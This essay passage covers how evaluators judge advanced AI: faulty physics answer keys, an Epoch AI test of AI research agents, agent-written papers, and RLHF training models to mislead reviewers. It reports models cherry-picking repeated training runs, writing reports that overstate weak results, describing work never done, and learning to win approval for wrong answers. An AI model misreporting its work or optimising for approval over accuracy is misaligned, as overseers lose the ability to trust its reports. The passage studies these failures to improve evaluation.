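Evaluators can avoid many of these disagreements by choosing problems with definite answers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A leading specialist would typically need a day or less to solve each one. The team asked for numerical answers so that it wouldn't need an AI grader to decide whether two differently written formulas were equivalent.

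Some of the experts' own reference answers contained errors. According to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first solved nearly 90% of the problems. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that when the researchers showed the model the reference answers, it kept its own answers on several problems. The physicists who had set those problems rechecked their calculations and found small mistakes. The model's final score was 98%. Some of the increase may have come from two problems whose wording allowed more than one convention, which the researchers also took into account in the grading.

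A mismatch between a model's answer and the answer key means different things depending on how accurate the model is. Suppose 8% of the answers in the key are wrong and the model's errors are independent of the experts'.

| Model's true accuracy | Score against the faulty key | Share of "wrong" answers that are actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 7% |
| 90% | 83% | 42% |
| 98% | 90% | 80% |

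An evaluator can safely assume that most mismatches between a weak model's answers and the answer key are the model's errors. When the model is very strong, most are errors in the key, even though the experts who wrote it are just as careful. Evaluators who learned to trust their keys when models were weaker could easily underestimate newer models.

A larger audit found the same problem in published tests. Physicists reviewed 250 answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors by the AI, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). The audit's report, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), attributes 63% of the cases to faults in the benchmarks, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous questions. On two of the six benchmarks, most of the problems came from grading.

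This kind of audit rechecks only the answers that a test marked wrong, so it can raise a model's score but never lower it. It misses wrong answers that the test marked right. *TheoPhysEval* probably has few of these, because a model is unlikely to reach the same wrong number as a physicist by accident. That could happen more easily if both relied on the same faulty reasoning, and some of the physicists had used AI to help solve their problems.

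The physicists could settle these disputes because they could redo the calculations. Astra's persistence was a good reason to check again, but a model can be just as persistent when it is wrong, as the FBI's examiners were in the Mayfield case.

### Reports that make the work look better

An evaluator reading an AI's research report has to judge both the research and the report's description of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a better way to train AI. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Their target was the improvement from a recent human invention that the models hadn't seen.

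Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training. But both models' reports suggested success, so the researchers had to check every result.

The models inflated their results partly by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best score. Scores vary by chance, so if a useless method's score has a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will typically be about 1.9 points above the average. Similarly, a large fingerprint database produces convincing look-alikes because it contains more prints that could resemble the searched print by chance.

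Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. The records of their work revealed more about the runs, which Fable 5 described there as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Both reports also described the models' methods in detail without making clear that the methods barely helped or that similar ones already existed. Owen and Bye note that the reports weren't directly untrue, so an evaluator could have checked every sentence and still been misled.

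Other AI-written papers made false claims. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. Scientists at US national laboratories had proposed the research directions and listed the conditions a good paper must meet. The agents readily produced papers that looked like real follow-ups, but none of the 135 met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

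In both tests, evaluators could compare the report with a record of what the AI had done. A reviewer who receives only the finished paper has to rely on how plausible it seems, and these papers seemed plausible.

### How training on approval can hide errors

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgments of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict which one they will prefer. In a common version,

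*chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).*

The developers then train the AI to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score measures approval, so a wrong answer scores as high as a right one if people find them equally convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared AI models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. They approved more answers after the training, although the models were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming tasks. Because these people had little time and the models were much weaker than today's, we can't infer from these figures how large the effect is for experts who check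 current systems.

More recent work shows that a reward model can learn experts' preferences even when the experts often disagree. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained one on scientists' ratings. In biology, the model predicted which of two items a scientist would rate higher for novelty 69% of the time, and for feasibility 62% of the time. Scientists acting as reviewers agreed with each other only 61% of the time. Developers could therefore train an AI to win experts' approval in fields where answers are hard to check. The accuracy figures measure how well the model predicts scientists' preferences, which may differ from what turns out to be true.

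The tests by Epoch AI and Welleck show that recent systems write reports that look better than the work behind them. Neither test varied the systems' training, so the results don't show whether training on approval was the cause.

Such training could weaken the protection a reviewer provides even if it makes the AI more accurate. For example, suppose half of an AI's answers are correct, and a reviewer approves 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Training then makes the AI produce only the kinds of answers the reviewer approves.

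| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 45 | 75 |
| Correct but rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong but approved | 15 | 25 |
| Wrong and rejected | 35 | 0 |

Training raises the AI's accuracy from 50% to 75%. But the reviewer, who used to catch 70% of the wrong answers, now catches none, because training has removed the errors this reviewer can recognise. About a quarter of the approved answers are wrong both before and after training, so the reviewer's approval is no more reliable than it was. A second look by the same person adds nothing, but a reviewer with different knowledge could still catch some of the remaining errors.

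Training an AI system on reviewers' approval selects for the qualities reviewers use to recognise a good answer, much as a fingerprint search selects for the resemblance examiners use to identify a print's source. In both cases, the remaining errors are harder to spot than random ones.

The comparison fails in several ways, and some of them make the problem worse for AI. Training can teach an AI new ways to convince people, whereas the prints in a database don't change in response to examiners' mistakes. The share of approved answers that are wrong could therefore rise above the quarter in the example, which is closer to what Wen and colleagues found.

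Other differences favor people evaluating AI systems. A search for someone who isn't in the database can only return the wrong people, but an AI in training can often get approval by giving a correct answer. The better reviewers are at spotting mistakes, the more often a correct answer will be the best way to get approval. Evaluators can also test some answers, as software maintainers do with reported flaws.
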